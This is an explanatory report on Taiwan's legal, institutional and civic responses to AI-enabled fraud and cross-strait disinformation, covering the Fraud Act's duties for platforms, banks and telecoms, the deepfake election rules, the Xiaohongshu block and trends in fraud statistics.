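# Taiwan's legal and civic response to AI-enabled fraud and cross-strait disinformation

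## What is Taiwan defending against, and which bodies respond?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people on an island off the south-east coast of China. Its people face two kinds of online deception. Criminals use fake advertisements, fake accounts and AI-made faces and voices to steal money. Other actors, some in China and some in Taiwan, use much the same tools to spread falsehoods about candidates, elections and the government. Since the end of 2019, Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, has passed several laws that apply to one or the other. Ministries, police, prosecutors and a small number of fact-checking groups respond day to day.

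### The political setting

The People's Republic of China regards Taiwan as its own territory and keeps open the option of taking it by force. Taiwan's government rejects the claim. After Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that no change in the island's politics could stop reunification, according to The Straits Times' *China responds to Taiwan local elections with new call for 'reunification'* (2026). Taiwan's agency for China policy, the Mainland Affairs Council, answered that Beijing should talk to the island's elected government with "no preconditions and equal dignity". China had sent dozens of warplanes and warships around the island the day before the vote.

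Taiwan's parties are divided mainly over how to deal with Beijing. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, rejects unification, and President Lai Ching-te, its chairman, says only Taiwan's people can decide their future. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, favours closer ties with China; its chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in April 2026. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Taiwan's Ruling Party Suffers Defeat in Local Elections* (2022) describes as centrist, has sought a position between the two.

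In parliament, though, the TPP has sided with the KMT. In June 2026 the two parties changed the rules on who may stand for office by 57 votes to 48, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature eases candidacy restrictions for some offenders* (2026). Lai won the presidency in January 2024, but the KMT won the most seats in the legislature at the same election, according to Freedom House's *Taiwan*. A new law on disinformation therefore needs opposition votes. The local elections did not change that, although they raised the number of the island's 22 cities and counties held by the DPP from five to ten, according to RUSI's *Taiwan’s Local Election is Bad News for Beijing*.

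The party divide also affects how people receive any action against Chinese influence. The DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, Puma Shen, is an academic expert on Chinese disinformation who campaigned under Beijing's sanctions and a Chinese investigation (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). The KMT sees a danger in the government's own actions. In the days before the vote, Cheng's office complained that searches and detentions of candidates and their staff raised doubts about electoral fairness, as RUSI's Philip Shetler-Jones notes. The party has also warned that the government could use the Anti-Infiltration Act, a 2019 law against covert foreign backing in politics, for partisan ends, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Because the DPP leads the government that runs the defences,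 the KMT has a standing reason to distrust them.

### Fraud for money and disinformation for politics

Telecom and online fraud made up between 18 and 31 per cent of all new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. A common type of fraud begins with an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, perhaps one in which a famous person appears to recommend an investment, and ends with a bank transfer. At their 2024 peaks, weekly scans of advertising platforms found 77,484 high-risk investment advertisements and 38,139 that impersonated someone, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). The weekly counts have since fallen steeply.

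Political disinformation has a less definite aim. Police told Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, that the most common type before the 2026 vote was smears on candidates or their associates. They also found invented opinion polls, misleading voting information and rumours of rigged counts. Some false posts did not mention the election. Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, described these as an attempt to make people doubt the government and the democratic system.

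Because fraud and political disinformation have different aims, they leave different evidence. A fraud succeeds only when somebody pays, so it leaves a victim with a loss, a bank record and usually a reason to complain. A political falsehood can succeed without anyone noticing a harm, and the people it persuades are the least likely to report it. The amount of money stolen is an imperfect measure of whether defences against fraud work, but there is no comparable unit for lost trust. Fraud is also a crime whoever commits it, whereas a false or unfair remark about a politician is often lawful speech.

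The methods, however, overlap heavily. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs said that fraudsters were mass-producing content with AI, changing accounts often and posing as other people. The police list of election disinformation includes posts that impersonate government agencies, news outlets and candidates. Both groups are also patient with accounts. Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist at Soochow University, told a forum in October that fan pages for sports, films and hobbies appear about six months before an election and slip in political posts as the vote approaches. Austin Wang of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has seen something similar in China-based content farms, which are sites or networks of pages that mass-produce articles or videos for traffic or propaganda. They post about health for most of the year, when they can operate as businesses, and switch to Chinese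 political themes when an election nears.

Paid advertisements are the other common tool, and the legislature has twice required checks on who is behind them. An anonymous buyer is easier to define in law than a falsehood. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 (the Fraud Act) requires platforms to verify who places and who pays for an advertisement. The current Public Officials Election and Recall Act (Taipei City Government, *公職人員選舉罷免法*, 2026) requires media companies and online services to check who is behind a campaign advertisement, refuse any that comes, directly or indirectly, from foreigners or from people and organisations in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and keep the advertisement and its targeting settings on file for four years.

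Much of this deception travels over a few foreign-owned services. The American company Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Google owns YouTube. A Japanese company runs LINE, the island's everyday messaging app, and the Chinese company ByteDance owns TikTok. Taiwan had 21.7 million internet users at the start of 2024, about 90% of its population, so a rule protects very few people if these companies ignore it. The ministry therefore took a modest first step under the Fraud Act in September 2024, when it designated four foreign operators of advertising platforms and asked them to name a legal representative in Taiwan by the end of October (Global Compliance News, 2024).

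### Deepfake, information operation, attribution

A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues, describes the first prominent case of that campaign. On the evening of 16 August 2023, several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording in which a voice like that of Ko Wen-je, the TPP's chairman and candidate, accused Lai of embezzlement and of deliberately holding up a trade agreement with the United States. The TPP immediately called the recording a fake and went to the police. Experts consulted by a fact-checking organisation could not determine whether it was genuine. On 25 August the Investigation Bureau, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, announced that it was very probably a deepfake.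 The announcement came nine days after the email and nearly five months before the vote, but the same delay in the last week of a campaign would extend past election day.

The legal definition, in Article 51-3 of the election act, differs a little from the everyday one. It covers false words or deeds of an actual person, made by "computer synthesis or other technological means" and convincing enough that others would take them for real, so AI is not essential. In November 2023 a doctored video of Lai circulated in which someone had cut the word "no" from a live broadcast and replaced or altered the sound, so that he seemed to endorse cooperation between the KMT and the TPP. The definition seems to cover this video whether the voice came from an AI model or from ordinary dubbing. It excludes an AI-made picture of a person who does not exist and a parody that would fool nobody.

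An information operation is an organised, concealed effort to shape what a population believes, often by or for a state. A deepfake of a celebrity recommending shares is ordinary crime, not an information operation. Just before the January 2024 vote, a digital book, *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, appeared online, full of falsehoods and insults about the outgoing president and the DPP. It spread quickly across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and Reddit, and reached Wikipedia. Hung and colleagues judge that the volume of material exceeded the capacity to correct it. This could happen without anyone finding a single item convincing, so skill at spotting deepfakes is only a partial defence against such an operation.

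Attribution means establishing who is behind an account, post or campaign, and with how much confidence. In the last week of the same campaign, a rumour spread that Lai had an illegitimate child, with a supposed DNA report as proof. Asia Fact Check Lab traced it to one account on X and another on a hacker forum. Each had published a single post, and the forum account was only days old. That pattern suggests a planned release but does not identify a person or a government. The police face the same obstacle. When reporters asked in November 2026 whether the current wave of election disinformation came from China, Kuo said this was hard to determine because the people responsible hide their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). For the same reason, a foreign internet address is weak evidence of where a post came from.

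### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) supervises online platforms under the Fraud Act. It deals mainly with Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok, sharing intelligence on new scams and pressing them to verify advertisers. It also runs Fraudbuster Web, a site where anyone can report a suspicious advertisement or message. Between its launch on 30 September 2024 and 13 July 2026, the site received 1,105,170 reports, of which the responsible agencies confirmed 542,082 as fraud. MODA has a separate election deepfake reporting site, which passes candidates' verified complaints to the platforms. On fraud, the ministry works under the Anti-Fraud Command Center of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The Fraud Act also binds banks, telecom companies, payment services, online shops and game companies, so it involves other regulators, including the National Communications Commission, which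 oversees telecoms and broadcasting.

The Central Election Commission (CEC) runs elections and directs the local election commissions. Its powers over platforms are narrow and date from amendments that the president promulgated on 9 June 2023, according to *嘉義縣選舉委員會第334次委員會議記錄* (2023), the minutes of a Chiayi County Election Commission meeting. A platform that fails to act on a candidate's properly documented request to take down a deepfake risks a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million. The CEC does not itself judge whether a clip is genuine.

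That task belongs to the police, specifically the National Police Agency's Criminal Investigation Bureau (CIB), whose laboratory examines suspected deepfakes. The police also investigate election disinformation as a crime. By 16 November 2026 they had handled 251 cases and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to the judicial authorities. These are the cases where the police could identify someone within reach of a Taiwanese court, so the figures are a poor guide to how much of the material comes from abroad.

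Prosecutors decide which cases go to court. Taiwan has no single offence of false information, so they must match each falsehood to a particular harm. The Supreme Prosecutors Office's *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a guide for prosecutors, uses the example of an AI-made photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly unsettled American share prices in May 2023. The guide lists several Taiwanese laws that such an image might break, including the election acts, the Criminal Code's ban on threats that alarm the public and the rules against market manipulation. If the harm is to an election, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender spread a deepfake of a candidate. In June 2026 the Taipei District Prosecutors Office opened a national centre for major deepfake disinformation cases, according to Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office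 Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026).

The National Security Bureau (NSB), the main intelligence agency, watches for operations from abroad and reports on them to the legislature. In October 2026 it reported more than 2.5 million "controversial" messages from China in the first nine months of the year, about 48 per cent more than the year before. The bureau decides which messages count as controversial, and the figure is the number of messages posted, which may be very different from the number read.

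Outside government, several civic groups check claims and study Chinese propaganda, but they have no power to compel platforms or speakers. The Taiwan FactCheck Center publishes reports on individual claims. People forward doubtful messages to Cofacts's chatbot, and volunteers write the replies. MyGoPen checks both scams and rumours, and has worked with Meta on a verification system for suspected fraud. Doublethink Lab and the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG) focus on Chinese influence, and Taiwan AI Labs uses AI to detect disinformation.

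### The main measures by date

Taiwan has no general law on platform content. The government proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it after public concern about censorship. Each body above therefore works under a narrow statute, such as one on fraudulent advertisements or on deepfakes of candidates during an election period. The AI Basic Act adds principles and tasks for ministries but no new penalties for platforms. When no statute covers a false story, the response comes mostly from fact-checkers.

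- 31 December 2019: the Legislative Yuan passes the Anti-Infiltration Act; anyone who campaigns, donates or lobbies on the instructions or money of a hostile outside power faces up to five years in prison, a penalty that Taipei Times (2026) reports as still current.
- 26 May 2023: the Legislative Yuan amends both election acts, as Taipei Times (2023) reported the next day; the changes include the deepfake rules.
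- 31 July 2024: the Fraud Act takes effect.
- 23 December 2025: the Legislative Yuan passes the AI Basic Act, by the date in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* (2025).
- 14 January 2026: the AI Basic Act takes effect on promulgation, under the official text in the Office of the President's *人工智慧基本法* (2026).

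## What does the anti-fraud law make platforms, banks and telecom companies do?

A scam that begins with a fake advertisement passes through an advertising platform, a messaging service, a phone network and at least one bank, and the Fraud Act gives each of them duties. Taiwan's cabinet had been working towards this for two years. According to the Executive Yuan's *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 2.0*, a programme of July 2022 had split the work into public education, blocking fraud on phone and internet networks, stopping the money and prosecuting offenders. But ministries relied mostly on persuasion and informal guidance with online platforms, an approach that achieved little, according to Lo Cheng-tsung's article on the Act in a Taiwanese technology-law journal.

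A typical investment scam begins with a Facebook advertisement in which a famous businessman appears to recommend shares. Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* gives an example that used the face of Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chip company Nvidia. People who click are taken to a LINE group, where accomplices pose as fellow investors and recommend a trading app that shows invented profits. Victims transfer money or hand cash to a courier, and usually discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money, after the gang has moved it on.

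### The advertisement

The duties on advertising cover only large platforms. The Act's text, printed in the Office of the President's *總統府公報 第7734號* (2024), defines an advertising platform as a business that sells advertising space online and is the last platform between the advertisement and the viewer. Under its calculation rule, MODA decides which of them to regulate based on the risk that fraudsters will advertise on the platform and whether its monthly visitors exceed 5 per cent of the population, a little over 1.1 million people. The ministry took the idea of a threshold based on risk and size from Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. The four operators it named in September 2024 were Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs LINE.

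A foreign operator with no office in Taiwan must appoint a legal representative there. Google chose the Taipei office of the law firm Baker McKenzie, according to PPC Land's *Taiwan designates Google as regulated online advertising platform under anti-fraud law*. The representative accepts official documents, such as fines and removal orders. It also tells the operator what Taiwanese law requires and helps it comply. If an operator appoints nobody, the authorities can serve documents by public notice, which takes effect the next day.

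Since 1 January 2025 the designated platforms have had to verify who places each advertisement and who pays for it. The ministry's verification rule allows checks in person or remotely. In a remote check, the advertiser must send a copy of an identity document and pass one further test, such as a digital certificate, a one-time password, a match with a bank account or a live video call. During the video call, the platform must ask random questions or use a similar check, and guard against recordings, masks and simulated faces. Some tests are much weaker than others. A one-time password, for example, shows only that somebody controls a phone. A gang could probably pass any of the tests by paying a real person to lend a name, but the police would then have a name to start from.

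Each advertisement must also show viewers a label identifying it as an advertisement, information about who placed it and who paid for it, a permit number if the product needs a permit, and a notice if it contains a deepfake or an AI-generated likeness of a person. The Act defines a deepfake in nearly the same words as the election law does. Where space is short, a label and a link are enough. If the platform has verified both parties and rated them low-risk, it need name only one of them. Winkler Partners point out that these duties still apply when an automated advertising network delivers the advertisement.

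The deepfake notice is weak because the platform is expected to get the information by asking its client, and a fraudster has no reason to answer truthfully. The rule is more useful for punishing the platform, because an unlabelled deepfake can lead to a fine without anyone first having to prove fraud.

Once the police, MODA or another authority reports a fraudulent advertisement, the platform has 24 hours to remove it, stop showing it or restrict access to it. The securities investment law had an earlier version of this deadline, with a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach, but only for investment advertisements. The Fraud Act covers every kind of scam advertisement. It also requires the platform to suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period and to give the police the advertiser's details, along with any messaging accounts and phone numbers in the advertisement. Handing over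 this information matters most to investigators because it connects the advertisement to the LINE group.

Much therefore depends on how quickly somebody reports the advertisement. The public and government agencies can both report through Fraudbuster Web, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) set up partly so that central and local officials could send notices electronically (MODA, *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*). Celebrities have had a separate channel since May 2024, at first a dedicated email address. By the end of August, 44 public figures had joined it, and some told the ministry that the impersonation was beginning to come under control (MODA, *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施*, 2024).

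A victim may also be able to claim from the platform. If a platform knows of a fraudulent advertisement and fails in its duties to remove it, report the advertiser or suspend the account, it and whoever placed and paid for the advertisement are jointly liable to people who lost money by believing it. A victim could therefore sue Meta for the whole loss instead of trying to find the fraudsters. A platform that never knew of the advertisement, or that removed it within the deadline and met its other duties, owes the victim nothing under this rule, even if many people clicked on it first. The Act also protects platforms from claims by customers whose advertisements or accounts they wrongly remove while carrying out its measures. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove whatever the authorities report.

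### The LINE group and the trading app

The law is much weaker for content other than advertisements. When the police or a ministry report suspected fraud in such content on an advertising platform, the platform must restrict or remove it, but the Act sets no deadline and lists no fine for failing to do so. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' manual for officials, *網路詐騙通報查詢網2.0 後臺操作手冊* (2025), also explains advertisements and other online content separately, and gives officials two kinds of document to send, a formal administrative order and a simple notice.

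The law is even harder to apply to a closed LINE group, because the duty concerns content that a platform publishes or broadcasts, and it is doubtful whether private messages among forty people fit that description. The Act also does not name app stores among the businesses it regulates, so the false trading app does not fit clearly into any of its categories. Online shops and game companies must take reasonable steps against misuse and suspend an account when the police report it for fraud.

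The authorities can cut off the website or server behind the app. Article 42 lets ministries and the police order internet providers to block a fraudulent site in an emergency. Providers usually do this by changing the response from the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address, so that users cannot reach the site. They can also block the numerical address itself, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *運用 DNS RPZ 自律機制停止解析違法網站處理參考程序* (2025) warns that most servers' addresses can change and that several sites may share one. Blocking a name and registering a new one are both quick and inexpensive. When a trading app exists for only a few weeks, blocking it quickly matters more than blocking it permanently.

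### The phone number

Gangs need phone numbers to call victims and open messaging accounts. The Act requires telecom companies to check an applicant's identity documents before signing a contract, and to check again if a customer transfers the line to someone else. If the police or the telecom regulator report a suspicious user, the company must verify that user again. If they report actual fraud, the company must restrict or cut off the service, and for the next three years it may give that customer no more than one number. The police can also tell the company which people other companies have repeatedly cut off, and the same limit then applies to them.

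Some rules cover foreign SIM cards, which gangs can bring into Taiwan and use by roaming without showing identification to a Taiwanese company. Before providing roaming to customers of foreign carriers that the regulator lists as high-risk, the local company must match each user's name and passport number with immigration records. A user with no record of entry gets no service unless they show identification at a counter. Companies must also stop a foreigner's prepaid card after the holder leaves the country or overstays. The Act left the Executive Yuan to decide when these database checks and the related fines would take effect.

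### The transfer

Banks, and companies that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, must take care to prevent fraudsters from using their accounts. When an account looks suspicious, they must check the customer's identity more thoroughly, and they *may* delay transfers, suspend some or all functions or refuse the business. They must keep the records for at least five years. When the police report a payment, the receiving bank must set the money aside and monitor it. If the police later confirm the fraud, the bank can return whatever is still in the account to the victim, so this provision helps only victims who report quickly.

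The Act mainly permits banks to take anti-fraud measures and protects them when they do, by releasing them from their duty of secrecy and from claims for damages. A bank can be fined under the Act for refusing information to another bank, failing to keep records or not cooperating with a police alert. It cannot be fined under the Act for failing to notice that a pensioner's savings are going to a stranger, and the Act does not make banks jointly liable to victims, as platforms can be. The protection probably makes banks that were hesitant to stop a payment more willing to do so, but it gives indifferent banks little reason to be more careful.

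The legislature strengthened this part of the Act on 30 December 2025. The president promulgated the changes on 21 January 2026, and they took effect two days later, according to a Changhua District Court judgment published by the Judicial Yuan. The police and prosecutors can now tell a bank or virtual-asset company to flag an account and suspend all its functions, without waiting for a bank to report it. Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025) also describes this change. The amendments also let the police give banks the identity of a person they believe fraudsters are targeting. A bank clerk can then speak to that customer before the transfer, or call the police to the branch.

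The amendment also provides for a shared data platform to look for suspicious accounts across banks and virtual-asset firms. Either the company that clears payments between banks or the one that pools credit records may run it, with the financial regulator's approval. The platform is meant to help detect gangs that split money among several banks, which can look harmless to each bank because it sees only its own part of a chain of transfers. The authorities and companies will also combine the financial data of many customers who have done nothing wrong, and the Act limits this only to what is "necessary".

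### The couriers and the sentences

Gangs use couriers to get cash out of the system. In the Changhua case, a first courier passed a victim's supposed investment to a second, who took it further up the chain. At this stage, payment companies also must watch for suspicious customers, may delay paying them, and must keep records for five years. Apart from these duties, the law relies on punishment.

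The basic offence is aggravated fraud under Article 339-4 of the Criminal Code, which carries one to seven years in prison. It covers fraud by three or more people, fraud in the name of an official and fraud that reaches the public over the internet. In 2023 the legislature added fraud using false images, sound or electronic records of another person, made by computer synthesis or other technical means. Li Chih-chiang (2025), an official who explained the Fraud Act in a Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau magazine, lists the use of false images among the crimes it covers.

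Article 44 of the Fraud Act raises the sentence by half, to between eighteen months and ten and a half years, when a group of three or more also uses one of the other methods. The 2023 change makes little difference for the typical advertisement, because a gang that advertises to the public online already qualifies for the increase. It matters for a private deepfake that reaches only one person, such as a copied voice on a phone call to a parent.

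Large frauds carry heavier sentences. The Ministry of Justice (2024) presented these sentences as part of a package of four laws that also gave investigators a legal basis for technical surveillance. Less than eighteen months later, the legislature lowered the thresholds. Taipei Times (2025) reported the new scale, shown here beside the old one.

| Amount | Act of July 2024 | Since 23 January 2026 |
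|---|---|---|
| NT$1 million or more | Ordinary range for aggravated fraud | 3–10 years; fine up to NT$30 million |
| NT$5 million or more | 3–10 years; fine up to NT$30 million | Same |
| NT$10 million or more | 3–10 years; fine up to NT$30 million | 5–12 years; fine up to NT$300 million |
| NT$100 million or more | 5–12 years; fine up to NT$300 million | At least 7 years; fine up to NT$500 million |

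The law now counts the money victims handed over instead of the offenders' gains, which the 2024 version used. This leaves less room to argue about how much each offender received. Offenders who involve people under 18, people aged 80 or over, or foreigners now face the same increase of one half.

Reduced sentences have become harder to get. Under the 2024 rules, a fraudster who confessed throughout and gave up any criminal proceeds was entitled to a lower sentence, so a courier might have qualified by surrendering a small fee while the victim was still missing a large sum. Now the offender must pay the full amount agreed in a settlement with the victim within six months, and even then the court can decide whether to reduce the sentence. Until the victim has been compensated, judges must also consider any luxury spending by the defendant, including expensive transport and gifts to others.

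These changes will take time to show up in judgments because Taiwanese courts apply the law in force when the crime took place, unless a later law is better for the defendant. In May 2026, the Changhua judges had to compare the earlier and later law for an offence committed before the amendment.

### Fines, and the first one on Meta

The Act's fines vary by industry, and each has a higher range for serious cases.

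| Breach | Company | Ordinary fine | Serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal representative after a warning; missed removal deadline; account not suspended on police notice | Advertising platform | NT$500,000–10 million | NT$2.5–100 million |
| Advertiser not verified; payer or deepfake not disclosed; no fraud-prevention plan or yearly transparency report | Advertising platform | NT$200,000–5 million | NT$1–25 million |
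| No check against the designated database; roaming or prepaid rules broken | Telecom company | NT$200,000–5 million | NT$1–20 million |
| Identity documents not checked; reported line not cut | Telecom company | NT$100,000–2 million | NT$500,000–10 million |
| Information withheld from another bank; records not kept; police alert not followed | Bank or virtual-asset company | NT$200,000–2 million | NT$1–10 million |

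A company that does not correct the problem can be fined repeatedly. The Act forbids fraudulent advertisements on platforms, but a platform that carries one can be penalised only for failures of process, such as not checking the advertiser or not acting on a notice.

MODA first used this system against Meta in May 2025, fining the company NT$1 million (about US$34,000) over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had placed or paid for them. The sum is small for Meta, but the ministry counted each advertisement as a separate breach. Even at the legal minimum of NT$200,000 per breach, a thousand such advertisements would bring fines of NT$200 million. Disclosure breaches are also easy to prove, because an official only has to look at the advertisement, whereas proving a missed deadline requires a record of the notice and of what the platform did in the next 24 hours.

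Google, LINE and Meta appeared with the Ministry of Digital Affairs in August 2024, a month after the Act took effect, and publicly promised to cooperate fully against fraud. The ministry says platforms also train their detection systems on fraud patterns that officials report. The government imposed its heaviest measure on a company that was not on the 2024 list of four.

### The block on Xiaohongshu

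Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) is a Chinese app for sharing photographs, shopping tips and advice, and had more than three million users in Taiwan. On 14 October 2025 the government wrote to its parent company in Shanghai through the Straits Exchange Foundation, which handles Taiwan's practical dealings with China. It asked for specific improvements and gave the company 20 days. The company did not reply, according to a government statement reported by the Central News Agency and quoted by NX, a contributor to the fact-checking site Cofacts. On 4 December the Ministry of the Interior ordered a one-year block on the app.

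The ministry publicly cited both fraud and security as grounds for the block. It had counted 1,706 fraud cases linked to the app, with losses of more than NT$200 million, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan blocks RedNote despite Facebook leading scams* (2025). The app had also failed official cybersecurity tests. An official of the Anti-Fraud Command Center told Focus Taiwan that users who opened the app would soon see only a loading screen (*Taiwan blocks Xiaohongshu amid fraud, security concerns*, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026) explains that the block worked through the DNS, so anyone with a virtual private network or a different DNS provider could still reach the app.

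The ministry blocked Xiaohongshu under Article 42 of the Act by declaring an "emergency event for fraud prevention", in the translation given in *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* (Chen, 2025). The Act has a separate blocking penalty for advertising platforms that seriously break their duties. That penalty comes with a fine and requires a panel of experts to meet, and for most breaches the authorities must first try slowing the platform's traffic. Article 42 requires neither a previous fine nor a panel, and has no time limit. The free-speech objection to the block starts from the fact that Article 42 was written to stop people reaching "fraud websites", which is an awkward description of a general social network on which some users commit fraud.

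Opposition parties immediately warned that the block could erode freedom of speech, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's opposition questions Xiaohongshu block as politically motivated* (2025). A KMT legislator also asked whether it was proportionate, as TVBS News' *KMT legislator questions RedNote ban’s proportionality* (2025) reports. The most damaging comparison was with Facebook, which remained open even though critics described it as a bigger source of scams. China's Taiwan Affairs Office made a similar point, alleging political manipulation and double standards in a statement translated in Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities’ crude ban on Xiaohongshu*.

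The government answered that the difference lay in cooperation. It argued in the December statement that every platform used in Taiwan had to follow Taiwanese law, and that ignoring one that refused would be unfair to those that complied. Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, repeated in August 2026 that the main reason for the block was the missing legal representative, which left investigators with nobody to contact after a fraud, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. This reasonably explains why the government treated Facebook and Xiaohongshu differently. It explains less well why there was an emergency, since the Act's ordinary penalties cover designated platforms that lack a legal representative.

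Officials have also defended the block by its results, and their figures vary:

- On 19 August 2026 the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, gave a fall of 80 per cent in fraud cases and 55 per cent in losses, as SETN's *中國小紅書遭封鎖後詐騙數下降80%* (2026) reports.
- Eight days later Liang gave a fall from 525 cases to 145, or 72 per cent, over nearly eight months, and about 66 per cent in losses.
- On 30 November the interior ministry compared the 11 months before and after the block. Cases had fallen by 77.2 per cent, and losses from more than NT$125 million to just over NT$35 million.

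The three sets of figures may differ because they cover different periods, but all show a large decline. This was almost certain once most people could no longer open the app. The figures cover only fraud on Xiaohongshu, so they cannot show whether the same sellers found the same victims on Instagram or Threads. That would take figures for online shopping fraud on all platforms. The remaining cases suggest that the block is incomplete, although some may be late reports of earlier frauds.

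The minister said in August that her ministry had sent the company a second registered letter and that another year's block was likely if the company did not reply. In mid-November, less than three weeks before the deadline, SETN noted that the government had still not published the conditions for lifting the order. On 30 November the interior ministry extended the block with no end date. The company had ignored the ministry's notices, appointed no representative and not registered for tax, and the app had failed all 15 security indicators that officials tested, according to New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026). The next day the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called fraud prevention an excuse in *Why does Xiaohongshu, an app for pet videos and life tips* (2026) and quoted an expert who thought the real worry was the app's influence on young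 Taiwanese.

The amendments that took effect in January 2026, between the first order and the extension, also changed one word in Article 42, which had given the blocking power to the ministries "and" the police. The word is now "or", so it is now clear that either can order a block without the other.

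## Has the anti-fraud law reduced fraud?

Reported fraud in Taiwan has fallen substantially since the Fraud Act took effect at the end of July 2024. Police received 18,204 cases in November 2024 and 11,437 in June 2026, while monthly losses fell from NT$12.6 billion to NT$4.7 billion. The Act probably accounts for part of the fall, mostly in scams that begin with a paid advertisement. The size of its effect is much harder to estimate because banks, police and platforms all changed their practices over the same two years, and Taiwan's older statistics counted fraud differently.

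### The police dashboard

The best data series comes from the 165 Anti-Fraud Dashboard, named after the police fraud hotline. According to the interior ministry's launch statement of 30 August 2024, the dashboard gives daily and monthly figures for the cases police accept and the money victims report losing, along with gangs broken up, proceeds seized and transfers stopped. It counts a case when the victim goes to the police, which in an investment scam can be months after the victim first saw the advertisement.

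Taipei Times and the financial news site Anue reported the early national totals. The later totals come from SETN's *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47% 刑事局跨域「聯防阻詐5.5億」* (2026) and PR Times' *MOI* (2026). The rows for October 2024, January 2025 and April 2025 are calculated from changes that officials reported alongside another month's total.

| Month | Cases | Losses (NT$ billion) | Average loss per case (NT$) |
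|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 18,150 | 12.0 | 660,000 |
| November 2024 | 18,204 | 12.6 | 690,000 |
| December 2024 | – | 12.4 | – |
| January 2025 | – | 9.5 | – |
| February 2025 | – | 6.1 | – |
| April 2025 | about 15,900 | about 7.7 | about 480,000 |
| June 2025 | 16,388 | 8.9 | 540,000 |
| April 2026 | 13,851 | 4.9 | 360,000 |
| June 2026 | 11,437 | 4.7 | 410,000 |

Between November 2024 and June 2026, fraud cases fell by 37 per cent and losses by 63 per cent. Between June 2025 and June 2026, a comparison that removes any seasonal pattern, cases fell by 30 per cent and losses by 47 per cent. Losses fell faster than cases because the average victim lost much less.

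The cabinet prefers a more flattering starting point, August 2024, when it set up the Anti-Fraud Command Center. In August 2026 it announced that monthly cases had fallen by 43 per cent and losses by 71 per cent since then, as Lu (2026) reports in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*. If the latest month resembled June 2026, losses in August 2024 were about NT$16 billion, well above any month in the table. Starting from an unusually bad month exaggerates a fall, because the months after it would probably have been better anyway.

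The timing does not clearly show that advertiser verification reduced losses. The duty to verify advertisers began on 1 January 2025, and losses halved between December and February. But the Lunar New Year holiday closed banks for about a week around the end of January, February is short, and many people who reported an investment scam in February had probably met the scammers before verification began. The financial regulator instead credited electronic police alerts, which by then reached 38 banks and the post office and cut the time needed to freeze a suspicious account to between 10 and 30 minutes, according to Anue.

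By June 2025 losses were back up to NT$8.9 billion. The lasting fall came sometime between then and April 2026, and that period is too long to attribute the fall to any one measure.

### Why the older statistics do not help

The older national figures, from the New Taipei City Police Department, are 29,509 cases and NT$7.3 billion in losses for 2022, and 37,823 cases and NT$8.9 billion for 2023. Compared with the dashboard figures, they imply that fraud rose sharply just as the Act arrived. Reported losses in the last three months of 2024 were about NT$37 billion, four times the total for all of 2023.

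Much of that jump probably comes from a change in counting, because the National Police Agency redefined what counts as a recorded offence in September 2024. Recorded fraud in New Taipei rose 505 per cent, from 3,233 offences in the first half of 2024 to 19,557 in the first half of 2025. The local police report *114年1-6月新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2025) attributes this rise to the new definition. Another of their reports, *113年新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2025), states that the change applied in every county. It also shows that New Taipei's clearance rate, the number of cases solved as a share of those recorded, stayed above 90 per cent from 2015 to 2023 and then fell to 53 per cent in 2024. The most likely explanation is that police had previously left many unsolved reports out of the count.

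Police-recorded fraud kept rising in 2025 while the dashboard figures fell. New Taipei police recorded 37,965 frauds that year, up from 22,007 in 2024, largely because the old definition applied for eight months of 2024. *Overview of the police's handling of fraud cases in 114* (2026) reports that police handled about 198,000 fraud cases nationally in 2025. That is about 16,500 a month, very close to the dashboard's figure for June, so the two series now seem to match.

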